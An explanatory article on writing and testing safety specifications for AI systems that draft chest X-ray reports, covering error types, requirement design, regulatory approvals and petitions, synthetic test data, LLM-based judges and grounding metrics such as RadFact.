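# Safety specifications for AI-generated radiology reports

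## How AI drafts a radiology report, and what a safety specification for it is

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images and write their conclusions in a radiology report. The doctor who ordered the examination acts on the report, often without ever looking at the images. In the past few years, developers have built vision-language models that can draft the report. These models take images and text as input and produce text. The radiologist then checks, edits and signs the draft. A safety specification for such a system sets out what it must and must not do, how to test whether it meets those requirements, and what happens when it fails.

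Hospitals want drafts because the number of images is growing faster than the number of people who can read them. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) cites Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that imaging demand in the United Kingdom rose by 8% in 2024, while the radiologist workforce grew by 4.7%. There is some evidence that drafts save time. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays an average of 14 seconds faster per image with drafts from a model called AIRead, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*.

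### One chest X-ray, from image to signature

Suppose a woman of 70 comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and a radiographer takes a chest X-ray. The images from that examination form a study. The hospital's software sends the study to the drafting system, along with whatever else the system accepts. The press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026) lists the inputs to one such system, made by the radiology software company Harrison.ai, as the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's clinical history and the reports of earlier studies. Radiologists call an earlier study or report of the same patient a prior. Priors matter a great deal because a shadow that has not changed in three years is much less worrying than one that was absent from last month's image.

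Inside the system, a vision encoder (a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers) passes its output to a language model. The language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, given the images, the supplied text and the draft so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the draft is complete. For a draft of T fragments y₁ … y_T and an input x, the probability of the whole text is

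P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x).

No factor in this product measures whether a sentence is true of the patient. "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung) is among the most common sentences in chest reports, so it starts with a high probability. When there is fluid, the signal from the image has to be strong enough to override that probability. "Unchanged from the previous examination" also starts with a high probability, and a model can produce it even when the hospital's archive supplied no previous examination.

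Training is meant to strengthen the signal from the image. Mall and colleagues at Harrison.ai describe training their model in three stages. They first trained a language model further on radiology reports. They then trained the vision encoder on about six million image-report instances to match each image with its own description and reject others, including some with nearly the same wording but a different clinical meaning. Finally, they tuned the combined model on conversations about images, adding extra examples of rare findings so that common ones would not dominate training. In total, they used about 6.5 million studies and 18 million conversations.

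The draft depends on more than the trained model. Mall and colleagues adapted contrastive decoding, which in one published form computes the next-word probabilities twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, and favours the words that depend on the real one. They also added a layer that can consult other models, depending on the task. Changing either part can change the drafts even if the model stays the same. A specification therefore has to cover testing of the complete product in a particular version, because results for the model alone may not apply to it.

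M4CXR, a Korean product, drafts a report in 2.3 seconds, according to Herald Business' *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작*. The draft appears where the radiologist would otherwise start dictating. Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, that the job shifts from dictating the full report to checking and editing statements, and that with long reports this is "a very challenging problem". The radiologist opens the images, compares them with the draft, corrects any errors and approves the text, which becomes the signed report.

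Most reports have the same main parts. The comparison line names the priors and their dates. The findings describe the image region by region, including what is absent. The impression is a short conclusion. For the woman with the cough, the comparison might read "Chest X-ray of 3 March", the findings "New opacity in the right lower lobe. No pleural effusion. Normal heart size", and the impression "Right lower lobe pneumonia". A busy emergency physician may read only the impression. A specification that covers only the findings would miss a draft in which every finding is correct but the impression is wrong.

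### Drafting, summarising and flagging

Vendors use similar terms for products that do different jobs. With some products, the radiologist reads the images and dictates findings, and a language model summarises the dictation into an impression. The model never receives an image, so a reader can check its output against the dictated text. Other products draft the report directly from the images. There is then no dictated text to compare with the draft, and the only way to check it is to read the images.

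Older software mostly flags possible abnormalities. A triage product, for example, looks for signs of one or a few conditions and moves suspicious studies up the radiologist's list. Innolitics' *VUNO Med-Chest X-ray Triage/VUNO Med-CXR Link Triage* (2024) describes one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in November 2024. A product's underlying technology doesn't reliably show whether it flags abnormalities or drafts reports. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), this product detects and localises suspected abnormalities, so it is detection software, not a drafting system.

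Developers of flagging tools have mainly had to show high sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases that the tool catches. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that report generation also demands high specificity, the share of normal cases that the tool correctly reports as normal. A specificity that would be excellent for a single-condition tool can leave a drafting system close to unusable, because each additional condition it checks for is another chance of a false positive. If a system checks for 40 abnormalities with 99% specificity on each, and the errors are independent, the chance that a healthy patient's draft contains at least one false abnormality is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At 99.9% specificity, it falls to about 4%.

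### What can be wrong in a draft

Six kinds of error recur in what follows. The examples are invented.

| Error | Text of the draft | Images and record |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Pacemaker in place." | No pacemaker on the image or in the record |
| Omission | No mention of a pneumothorax | Air around the left lung, which has partly collapsed |
| Wrong side | "Left pleural effusion." | The fluid is on the right |
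| Wrong severity | "Small pneumothorax." | A large one that compresses the lung |
| False comparison | "Unchanged since the previous study." | The opacity has doubled in size, or there is no prior |
| Misplaced certainty | "Pneumonia." | A faint shadow that may be pneumonia or only a shallow breath |

Fabrication, which the literature often calls hallucination, remains common, though its frequency varies widely between models. Mall and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed comparison by Hong, published in 2026, that found hallucination rates of 5.7% for the company's earlier model Harrison.Rad 1, 10.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5, 19.3% for MAIRA-2 and 53.8% for MedRAX. This report takes these figures secondhand from the maker of the best performer, and newer models have since appeared. Mall and colleagues also don't specify whether the rates are per report or per sentence, so 5.7% could mean one fabrication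 in every 18 reports or, much worse, one in every 18 sentences.

Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they generally measure findings poorly and do not locate them precisely.

Omissions, unlike the other errors, leave no trace in the text. A radiologist who checks each sentence of the draft against the image can catch a wrong side or a fabricated pacemaker, but no sentence will prompt a look at the collapsed lung that the draft left out. Errors are also harder to count than the table suggests, because one mistake can fit more than one row. If the draft says "left pleural effusion" when the fluid is on the right, the mistake can be counted as a wrong side, or as a fabrication on the left plus an omission on the right. Testers with different counting rules will report different error rates for the same drafts, so a specification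 has to state which rule to use.

### The parts of a requirement

"The system shall be accurate" is of no use in a specification, since nobody could ever show that a system had breached it. A requirement is one testable statement, and it needs a condition, a limit, a test, a consequence and a person responsible. For wrong-side errors it might read as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

> In draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department, at most 2 in 1,000 statements that name a side may name the wrong one. Two radiologists test this on 3,000 such statements before launch and after every software update. If the system fails, the head of radiology is responsible for switching off drafting for these studies the same day.

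The condition is the first clause. It keeps a good result on adults from standing in for a result on children, whom nobody tested.

The limit looks simple and hides a choice. On one reading, the system passes if the radiologists find no more than 6 errors in 3,000 statements. But a sample with 6 errors is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 4 in 1,000, twice the limit. On the stricter reading the test has to show that the true rate lies below 2 in 1,000. If testers find no errors in n independent statements, the upper 95% bound on the true rate is about 3/n, so they need some 1,500 statements without a single error. With 3,000 statements they can tolerate one error and no more. Both readings fit the words of the requirement as it stands, and they differ sixfold in the number of errors they allow. (Statements from the same report are not independent either, which pushes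 the necessary sample up further.)

Setting a limit is harder still, because radiologists make errors and disagree with one another. Mall and colleagues cite the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, in which evaluators rated drafts from Harrison.Rad 1 clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time. Reports written by radiologists got that rating 79.6% of the time, so even they would have fallen short of a 95% minimum.

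The test has to specify a reference standard, which is the answer testers compare a draft with. In the example, this is the judgement of two radiologists, and a careful author would add what happens when they disagree. The specification also needs a consequence and a person responsible, because without them a hospital can record a breach and take no action.

Nobody can write and test a requirement of this kind for every finding that a draft might contain. There are thousands of possible findings, and Blankemeier told Palmer that testing each one "would be infeasible". To show that a system misses fewer than 5% of cases of just one condition, testers need about 60 confirmed cases with no misses. If the condition occurs in 1 of every 1,000 studies, they would need a random sample of about 60,000 studies to find that many. They can search an archive for known cases instead, but they will then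 find mainly the cases that a radiologist noticed and reported, which may well be the easier ones. Finding a reasonable substitute for exhaustive testing is one of the main open problems in specifying these systems.

Much of a specification concerns four properties of the system. Grounding is the link between a statement in the draft and the image region or record entry that supports it. A grounded sentence about a nodule comes with a mark at the right spot on the image, and a grounded comparison gives the date of the earlier scan. Calibration is the match between the confidence expressed in the draft's statements and how often those statements are right. If a specification defines "probable" as 80%, then about 80 of 100 patients whose drafts contain "probable pneumonia" should turn out to have pneumonia.

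A system's scope is the set of studies, patients and findings for which it has been tested and hospitals may use it. Outside its scope, the system should abstain, producing either no draft or no statement about the finding in question. Degradation is any fall in performance after deployment, whether from a new X-ray machine, a software update or another cause. It is visible if the hospital first learns of it from routine measurements rather than from harm to a patient.

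Besides these properties, specifications rely heavily on a single score for the quality of the whole report and on the radiologist's review before signing.

### Which systems regulators have approved

South Korea has moved furthest. On 26 June 2026 the company DEEPNOID announced that the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety had approved M4CXR as a Class 3 medical device (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval from the Ministry of Food and Drug*). M4CXR drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of normal and abnormal findings. Bizhankook dates the approval itself to April and adds that Pusan National University Hospital signed the first supply contract. The approval was based on a retrospective trial at several hospitals, which compared the rate of incorrect diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' own reports. It found the drafts non-inferior, meaning worse by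 no more than a margin the investigators fixed in advance. Kim's article gives neither the margin nor the error rates, so a reader cannot tell how demanding the comparison was. The trial also tested unedited drafts, so it does not show what happens when a radiologist works from one.

AIRead comes from another Korean company, Soombit.ai. Yoo (2025) reported in *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea* that Soombit.ai had received the country's first approval for a clinical trial of generative AI software that drafts X-ray readings. Approval for a trial does not include permission to sell the software.

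Korean specialists have been more cautious than the ministry. For a 2025 position statement of the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, twenty thoracic radiologists reviewed 60 cases with drafting software. They reached a positive consensus only for health screening, on the tool's reliability and on its use in hospitals where a radiologist validates each report. The blogger jryoungw lists these results in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, with no positive consensus for emergency rooms, intensive care or any other setting. The survey predates M4CXR's approval and used other products, so it provides little evidence about M4CXR.

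In 2026, the US FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to drafting systems from three companies. Cognita, which belongs to the large practice Radiology Partners, received it in March. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes Cognita's product as reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology with that status. Aidoc received the designation for First Read in June, and Harrison.ai received it in November.

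Breakthrough designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, flexibility in trial design where appropriate and priority in the review queue, but it does not clear the device for sale. Palmer notes that the FDA does not normally explain why a device has qualified. Clearance comes at the end of a review, when the agency accepts that a device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already lawfully on the market; a device with no such predecessor needs another form of authorisation. Harrison.ai says in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* that 16% of Breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation. Korea also separates its "innovative medical device" designation from permission to sell. By January 2026 the ministry had designated 133 devices and approved 62 of them, according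 to 정 in *식약처, 작년 혁신의료기기 45개 지정 '역대 최다'… 생성형 AI 첫 등장*.

A designation can also be much narrower than the product. Aidoc (2026) describes First Read as a broad chest X-ray system, but its designation covers four life-threatening findings. A device's intended use is the manufacturer's legal statement of what the device does, for which patients, on which images and who may use it. A hospital that reads only the headline, and not this statement, could easily think the designation covers the whole chest.

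Palmer wrote in June 2026 that the FDA had authorised none of these drafting tools, and that US practices were using them only in research studies with ethics board approval. Harrison.ai still described its device as investigational in late November. By early December 2026, no news had appeared of the FDA clearing a system that drafts reports from images, although only the FDA's device database could confirm whether it had.

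## From a hazard to a written requirement

The safety specification of a drafting system is spread across at least seven documents, written by people who may never meet. The manufacturer states the intended use, writes the test protocol, and keeps a risk file, which follows the international standard ISO 14971 and pairs each known hazard with the measures against it. The hospital runs an acceptance test and writes a safety case, which is its argument that the system is safe enough in its own departments. The manufacturer and the hospital also sign a purchase contract. Two more documents shape every draft: the radiology department's report template and the prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the language model receives with each study.

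| Document | Who writes it | What it can bind | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Manufacturer | What the manufacturer may claim, for which patients, images and users | The regulator or, in the EU, a notified body (a certifier that a government has authorised) |
| Risk file | Manufacturer | The product's design and the controls it must have | The notified body or the regulator's inspectors |
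| Test protocol | Manufacturer | The version tested, on the kinds of case tested | The regulator or notified body, before sale |
| Safety case and acceptance test | Hospital | Local use: which departments and scanners, and when to switch off | The hospital's clinical safety officer or governance board |
| Purchase contract | Both parties | Notice of updates, access to logs, remedies | The parties, and a court if they fall out |
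| Report template | Radiology department | Headings and mandatory fields | The head of department |
| Prompt | The manufacturer's engineers, sometimes the hospital's | Nothing; it makes some words likelier than others | Often nobody outside the company |

A hazard can go uncontrolled even when the safety documents look complete. A manufacturer's risk file may count on the radiologist to catch a certain error, while the hospital's safety case assumes that the manufacturer has already dealt with it, and nobody has measured how often radiologists catch it. A vague intended-use statement can cause a similar problem. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), a letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology objects that some statements for radiology AI describe the user too vaguely to separate the physician who interprets the images from other staff who handle the software. If the risk file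 relies on an expert reader to catch errors, such a statement removes that control.

An AI product's certificate may not cover all the software that produces a report. a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that the notified body Scarlet had certified its CT product, a2z-Drafter, in the EU. The product detects 182 findings and puts them in a structured list, which the hospital's own reporting system can then turn into draft text. If the list has a collapsed lung on the right and the text has it on the left, the fault may lie in software that the certificate does not cover, and only the hospital's acceptance test would find it. The company says it tested each finding separately against criteria set in advance, which is feasible for a closed list but not for free text. The announcement does not give the criteria.

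### The wrong side, from harm to requirement

In ISO 14971, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The analysis therefore starts with how an error could harm the patient. Suppose a man has a large pneumothorax on the right, but the draft reads "Large left pneumothorax" and the radiologist signs it. A junior doctor relying on the report puts a chest drain into the left side and may injure the only lung that is working properly. On a five-point severity scale, this is a 5. The same error about an old, healed rib fracture might be a 1, so it is better to rate the hazard separately for each finding than to average across them.

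A model can report the wrong side for several reasons. On a frontal chest X-ray, the patient's right side appears on the viewer's left, and a model learns this convention only from examples. Developers who enlarge a training set by mirroring images can make those examples inconsistent unless they also swap "left" and "right" in the reports. The image may arrive flipped or without the radiographer's side marker. The model may copy "left" from a prior report that describes last year's pneumothorax. It may also give the correct side in the findings but change it in the impression. Better training data would help the model learn the convention but would not fix a missing marker.

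Next comes the number. For one hospital, the expected count of wrong-sided procedures in a year is

H = N × e × m × a,

where N is the number of statements that name a side and could lead to a procedure, e is the share of them with the wrong side in the draft, m is the share of those errors that radiologists miss, and a is the share of missed errors on which a doctor acts. Take N = 20,000, m = 1 in 10 and a = 1 in 20 (all invented). If the hospital accepts at most one such procedure in five years, so that H = 0.2, then e may be at most 0.2 / (20,000 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.002. That is the limit of 2 in 1,000 in the example requirement given earlier.

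The result is only as accurate as the value used for m, which the manufacturer does not control and the hospital has rarely measured. If radiologists miss three wrong sides in ten, the limit drops to about 0.7 in 1,000. The choice of H also depends on whether events are counted at one hospital or across all of a manufacturer's customers. One event in five years may sound tolerable to a hospital, but a manufacturer with 100 such customers should expect 20 a year.

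With the missing parts added, the requirement might read:

In draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults, at most 2 in 1,000 statements that name a side may name the wrong one, and at least 98% of findings in paired structures must name a side. Before showing a draft, the software compares the sides in the findings with those in the impression and withholds the draft if they conflict. The department logs every corrected side and reviews the log weekly. A radiologist who discovers a wrong side in a signed report phones the referring doctor at once, and the department reports the event to the manufacturer and the regulator.

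Without the 98% clause, a system that writes "pleural effusion" and never mentions a side would pass with no errors.

The requirement needs two test sets. A random sample of ordinary studies gives the error rate but will contain few of the situations that cause the error, so the second set deliberately includes patients whose heart lies on the right, images without a marker, and patients whose prior study shows the same condition on the other side. Testers have to report the two results separately, because the error rate on deliberately hard cases isn't the rate in routine use. They should determine the correct side from the images, not the old signed reports, since radiologists also mix up left and right. Their counting rule has to cover borderline cases too. For example, if there is fluid on both sides and the draft mentions only the left, they might count an omission but not a wrong-side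 error.

The runtime check catches only contradictions between the findings and the impression. If both put the pneumothorax on the wrong side, the draft passes the check. Comparing the text with a region that a separate model has marked on the image could catch this error, but it would also cause some false alarms.

In practice, reporting is the weakest step. In the United Kingdom, users and patients can report a device through the Yellow Card scheme, and manufacturers report through an online system, MORE. Both are underused, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which describes trials of new kinds of evidence with four manufacturers. The American College of Radiology considers the American complaints database, MAUDE, inadequate for radiology AI, because radiologists who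 disagree with the software rarely stop work to file a report. Unless the requirement calls for a log, every wrong-side error that radiologists correct before signing is lost with the draft, and those corrections are the best early sign that the error rate is rising.

### The same hazard in a prompt

In the terms of ISO 14971, a prompt instruction such as "Always state the correct side" is at most a risk control, a measure meant to lower a risk. A developer can add it much faster than a written requirement, and it may help, but it sets no limit on the number of errors, and the developer can delete it in the next update without telling anyone. To measure its effect, testers would have to run the same test set with and without the instruction and check whether it introduces new errors. For example, the model might leave out the side more often.

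One of the MHRA trials shows why the second step matters. SmartGuideline, a tool that answers doctors' questions from British clinical guidelines, restricts its language model to retrieved guideline text. In an early version, testers found no hallucinations in 413 answers, compared with 6 in 80 from ChatGPT-4o. But the control also left 35 of the 413 questions unanswered, while ChatGPT-4o answered all 80 of its questions. After changes to the tool, a second round found no hallucinations and 5 unanswered questions in 436, compared with 23 hallucinations and 3 unanswered questions for ChatGPT-4o.

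Anyone filling in a risk file should be wary of how the MHRA report derives risk scores from these counts. Testers saw no hallucinations from SmartGuideline, so the report gives hallucinations a score of 1 for both likelihood and severity. But zero in 436 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, and the harm from a wrong drug dose does not depend on whether testers have seen one. Unanswered questions also got a severity of 1, on the argument that a doctor cannot act on an answer they never received. That is reasonable for a question-and-answer tool, but a manufacturer of drafting software who used the same scale would rate a pneumothorax omitted from the draft as harmless.

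### What regulators ask for

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published guidance specifically on generative AI devices in January 2025, the same month its Digital Medical Products Act came into force. Kwon summarises the guidance for the ministry in *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea*. It covers which products count as generative AI devices, with case studies, as well as how to write the application, risk analysis throughout the product's life, and performance evaluation. Kwon's summary contains no error limits, so it can't be used to determine how good a draft has to be.

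The FDA has no finished equivalent. It published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on 7 January 2025 and took comments until April (PolicyRisk, 2025). The draft explains what a manufacturer should include in a marketing submission and how to manage the device's risks from development through use. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the FDA's B-list, its second tier of priorities, for the year ending in September 2026. On 2 October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the priorities for fiscal 2027, so the document was probably still a draft. Even when final, FDA guidance contains recommendations that do not bind manufacturers.

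Separate FDA guidance from January 2026 affects which products face review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency may choose not to enforce device rules against some documentation tools if a clinician remains involved and the tool does not analyse the image. This might cover software that condenses a radiologist's dictation, but it would not cover software that drafts a report from the X-ray.

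In August 2026 the FDA went further in a discussion paper on generative AI devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for submissions, but its ideas bear directly on drafting systems. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impractical when inputs and outputs are open-ended. It is instead considering an approach similar to how a profession examines a physician, with benchmark tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The wrong-side requirement would then rely less on the 3,000 test statements and more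 on the weekly log, which would have to be much better than the logs hospitals keep today.

The paper treats the prompt as part of the device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that changes to prompts, guardrails or the underlying model can make a product's intended use harder to limit. The prompt should therefore be under the same version control as the trained model.

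In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already applies, and a2z-Drafter is certified under it as a Class IIb device, the second-highest class. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices with an AI component that need a notified body's approval. Manufacturers will have to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life (Article 9), design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to over-reliance (Article 14), and state its accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use (Article 15). Hospitals will have to follow those instructions and monitor the system (Article 26). The Act sets no minimum accuracy. An amending regulation in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, so a hospital that wants a declared error rate before then has to ask for it in the contract.

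The UK's Royal College of Radiologists addresses the people who buy and use the software. Its 2026 draft standards, Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, contain clauses that a hospital could copy into a contract:

- "AI algorithms should be deployed and used only for their intended use."
- "The accuracy of the AI algorithms must be clearly declared".
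- "LLM-generated reports require verification by radiologists for accuracy and context."

None of the draft's six standards contains a number. The second requires vendors to state their accuracy, so a vendor can comply by reporting that its accuracy is poor. The third names the person responsible for verification but doesn't specify how thorough it must be. Another says that AI must not add to the radiologist's burden, which is in tension with thorough verification because checking every mention of left or right against the image takes time. The college also wants vendors to declare which abnormalities their software evaluated. These standards are useful starting points, but the hospital still has to set a limit, a way to test it and a consequence for exceeding it.

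### Synthetic reports as test evidence: Philips AutoImpression

Testing for rare errors requires rare cases, and hospitals have few of them to share. Philips suggested to the MHRA's programme that a language model could generate synthetic reports instead. The product under study, AutoImpression, writes a report's impression by summarising the radiologist's own findings. It was at an early stage of development.

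Philips started from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from one Boston hospital. It prompted a language model to rewrite real reports with different findings, keeping the format, scan type and reason for the examination. This produced about 4,000 synthetic reports. A second model call wrote an impression for each report that lacked one. Another language model, the judge, then scored the impressions from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness.

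Philips tested whether the judge could be trusted by planting errors in reports. It altered 20 real and 20 synthetic reports in five ways each, including swapped sides, swapped organs and reversed negations, which produced 100 faulty real reports and 100 faulty synthetic ones. The design is sound because the testers know what the judge should find, but the numbers are small. If side swaps counted as one of the five alterations, each group of 100 contained 20 of them, and a judge that caught all 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such errors. The main text of the MHRA case study does not give the share of planted errors that the judge caught, which is the most important result for the wrong-side hazard.

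Two certified radiologists looked at 70 reports with their impressions and stated whether they agreed with the judge's scores. Across both radiologists, agreement was 84% for clarity, 78% for groundedness, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness. Seeing the judge's scores first may have inclined them to accept those scores, so these figures could overstate agreement. When the radiologists gave their own scores, one's agreement with the judge was only fair and the other's ranged from fair to good.

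According to the comments, the judge gave nearly everything a high mark, often a 9. It preferred impressions that recommended a next step, even when the radiologists considered that step inappropriate, such as surgery. It also lowered the groundedness score when an impression left something out, whereas the radiologists counted omissions under completeness. The judge and the radiologists would therefore have applied a specification requiring "a groundedness score of at least 8" differently.

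The synthetic reports were plausible enough that one radiologist could not tell them from real ones. As Philips intended, they also contained diagnoses that were absent from the real set. In a separate exercise, the two radiologists rated how closely 20 synthetic reports resembled their originals. Their ratings showed no significant positive correlation on any question, so they did not give the automated similarity measures a reliable benchmark.

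The MHRA notes that UK device law does not specify whether or how synthetic data may count as evidence, and it recommends work on standards for such data. It also warns that using one language model to grade another's output can be circular, because both may miss the same errors. Because a synthetic report has no patient or X-ray behind it, it cannot reveal that a system drafting from images examined the wrong lung, though it can reveal that the system changed "right" to "left" between the findings and the impression.

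### The petition to skip FDA review

In the United States, the FDA, as an outside reviewer, examines the manufacturer's test evidence before hospitals can buy the product. Most radiology AI is cleared through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising, acting for Harrison.ai, asked the FDA to waive this step for some products. The request covered four types of software for detection, diagnosis and triage, according to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with one earlier clearance of a related type could have launched further products without a new 510(k). In return, it would have had to monitor them after sale, train users and disclose more about them.

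The case for the petition is that AI tools are reaching American patients too slowly. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that these patients go without tools that are routine in Europe, Britain and Asia, and that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It objects in particular to studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. These studies are slow and expensive, and the company thinks tests of the software alone could often replace them. It also says that manufacturers quietly remove findings from their products to get through review, and that nobody counts how often. Harrison.ai has an obvious commercial interest in these arguments, but its last point still deserves an answer, because patients can also be harmed when a product no longer reports a finding.

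The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. In a letter quoted by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that "holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing such devices. The petition would have let each manufacturer judge its own risks and decide what monitoring was proportionate, and it gave the FDA no way to evaluate the individual plans. The agency suggested that companies instead use change plans agreed in advance.

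The FDA and Harrison.ai cite the same statistic. Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) submission under one product code for such software on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance. The FDA takes this as proof that an earlier clearance does not predict adequate testing, while Harrison.ai takes it as a sign that the demands are unreasonable. The FDA has the stronger argument on the narrow question that the petition raised, because if experienced manufacturers regularly submit inadequate tests, their experience is a poor reason to stop reviewing those tests. Judging whether the demands are too high would require knowing how many of the devices improved after a hold, which neither side has published.

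The petition also claimed that users readily detect changes in performance by looking at the images. This is plausible when a report puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side, because the radiologist can see the pneumothorax on the screen. The FDA disagreed, citing mammography, where a physician often needs a biopsy to learn whether the software was right to flag a finding, and the result may come too late to prevent harm. The petition's argument may therefore hold for only some of the hazards in a risk file.

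Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology took a middle position and listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition in modified form. It said exempt products should go only to sites with readers qualified to interpret the images unaided. Their makers should publish a summary of each device and of its results after sale, and both makers and hospitals should take part in an independent national registry. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in that recommendation. Its position on reader studies was close to Harrison.ai's. It said that tests of the software alone may be enough if all users are qualified experts. Its members worried most that the exemption would move the job of proving safety from the manufacturer and the FDA to hospitals, which are not paid for it, and that small practices would have to take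 the vendor's word.

Drafting software was not among the four types. The college still asked the FDA to ensure that clearance of a narrow, single-task device would not exempt a later product built on a broad foundation model from premarket review, unless that product did a similarly narrow task. Detection software can easily become drafting software, as a2z-Drafter shows. Under the exemption, a product that detects many findings might have entered the market without that review, and a hospital's reporting system could have turned its output into sentences the next day.

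## Grounding each statement in the images and the record

The wrong-side requirement tests whether a statement is true, whereas grounding concerns what supports it. Specifications use "grounding" for three different properties. Suppose a draft contains "Small left pleural effusion", and the software has drawn a matching box on the image. The statement is true if there is a little fluid around the left lung. The box is in the right place if it encloses that fluid. The model used the image if it would have written something else for an image without fluid.

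Each property can hold without the others. "No pneumothorax" is true of most patients, so a model that ignores the image will usually get it right. Fluid collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient stands, so a model can place a box fairly well from the word "effusion" alone. A model can also use the image and still be wrong, for example by mistaking a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. Testers therefore need a separate test for each property. They can check truth against radiologists' readings and location against regions radiologists have marked, but they have to change the image to check whether the model used it.

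A statement in a radiology report can be true without being supported by the images or the record. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the discussion at a February 2025 workshop on hallucination held by the UK regulator, the MHRA, and is not formal policy. Participants described "faithfulness hallucinations", which are accurate outputs that come from the language model's general knowledge instead of the material it is supposed to use. For example, a draft might mention "degenerative changes in the spine" for an 85-year-old man whose spine is barely visible on the image. He very probably has them, but the statement is still a fabrication, and a test that checks only for truth would pass it.

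### MAIRA-2 and the RadFact scores

Grounded reporting of chest X-rays began at Microsoft Research. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) defined a grounded report as a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation, with one or more boxes if the observation has a location. Their model, also called MAIRA-2, writes boxes the same way it writes words. Its vocabulary includes extra tokens for positions on a 100 × 100 grid, and after a sentence it can output the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box. The box is therefore another prediction, which shows the radiologist where to look but does not record which pixels led to the sentence.

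Many sentences get no box because the definition does not require one for statements of absence ("No pneumothorax"), normal regions or diffuse abnormalities. In a healthy patient's report, almost no statement has a box to support it.

Bannur and colleagues developed RadFact to score such reports. It uses a language model, Llama 3 70B, to check whether the radiologist's original report entails each sentence of the draft, meaning that the sentence must be true if the report is. It then checks whether the draft entails each sentence of the original report.

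- Logical precision is the share of draft sentences that the reference report entails. Fabrications lower it.
- Logical recall is the share of reference sentences that the draft entails. Omissions lower it.
- Grounding precision covers only draft sentences that have a box and correct text. It is the share of these whose box is also correct.
- Spatial precision is the share of all draft sentences with a box in which both text and box are correct.

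A draft's box is correct if at least 50% of its pixels lie inside the boxes of the matching reference sentences. Grounding recall and spatial recall instead measure whether the draft's boxes cover at least 50% of each reference box.

Here is an invented example.

| Reference report | Draft | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| "Left pleural effusion." | "Left pleural effusion." | 80% of the draft's box lies inside the reference box and covers 70% of it |
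| "Opacity in the right lower lobe." | "Opacity in the right lower lobe." | The draft's box spans the whole right lung: 30% of it lies inside the reference box, and it covers all of that box |
| "Healed fracture of the right sixth rib." | Missing | Reference box only |
| "Normal heart size." | Missing | None needed |
| "No pneumothorax." | "No pneumothorax." | None needed |
| Missing | "Nodule in the left upper lobe." | Draft box only |

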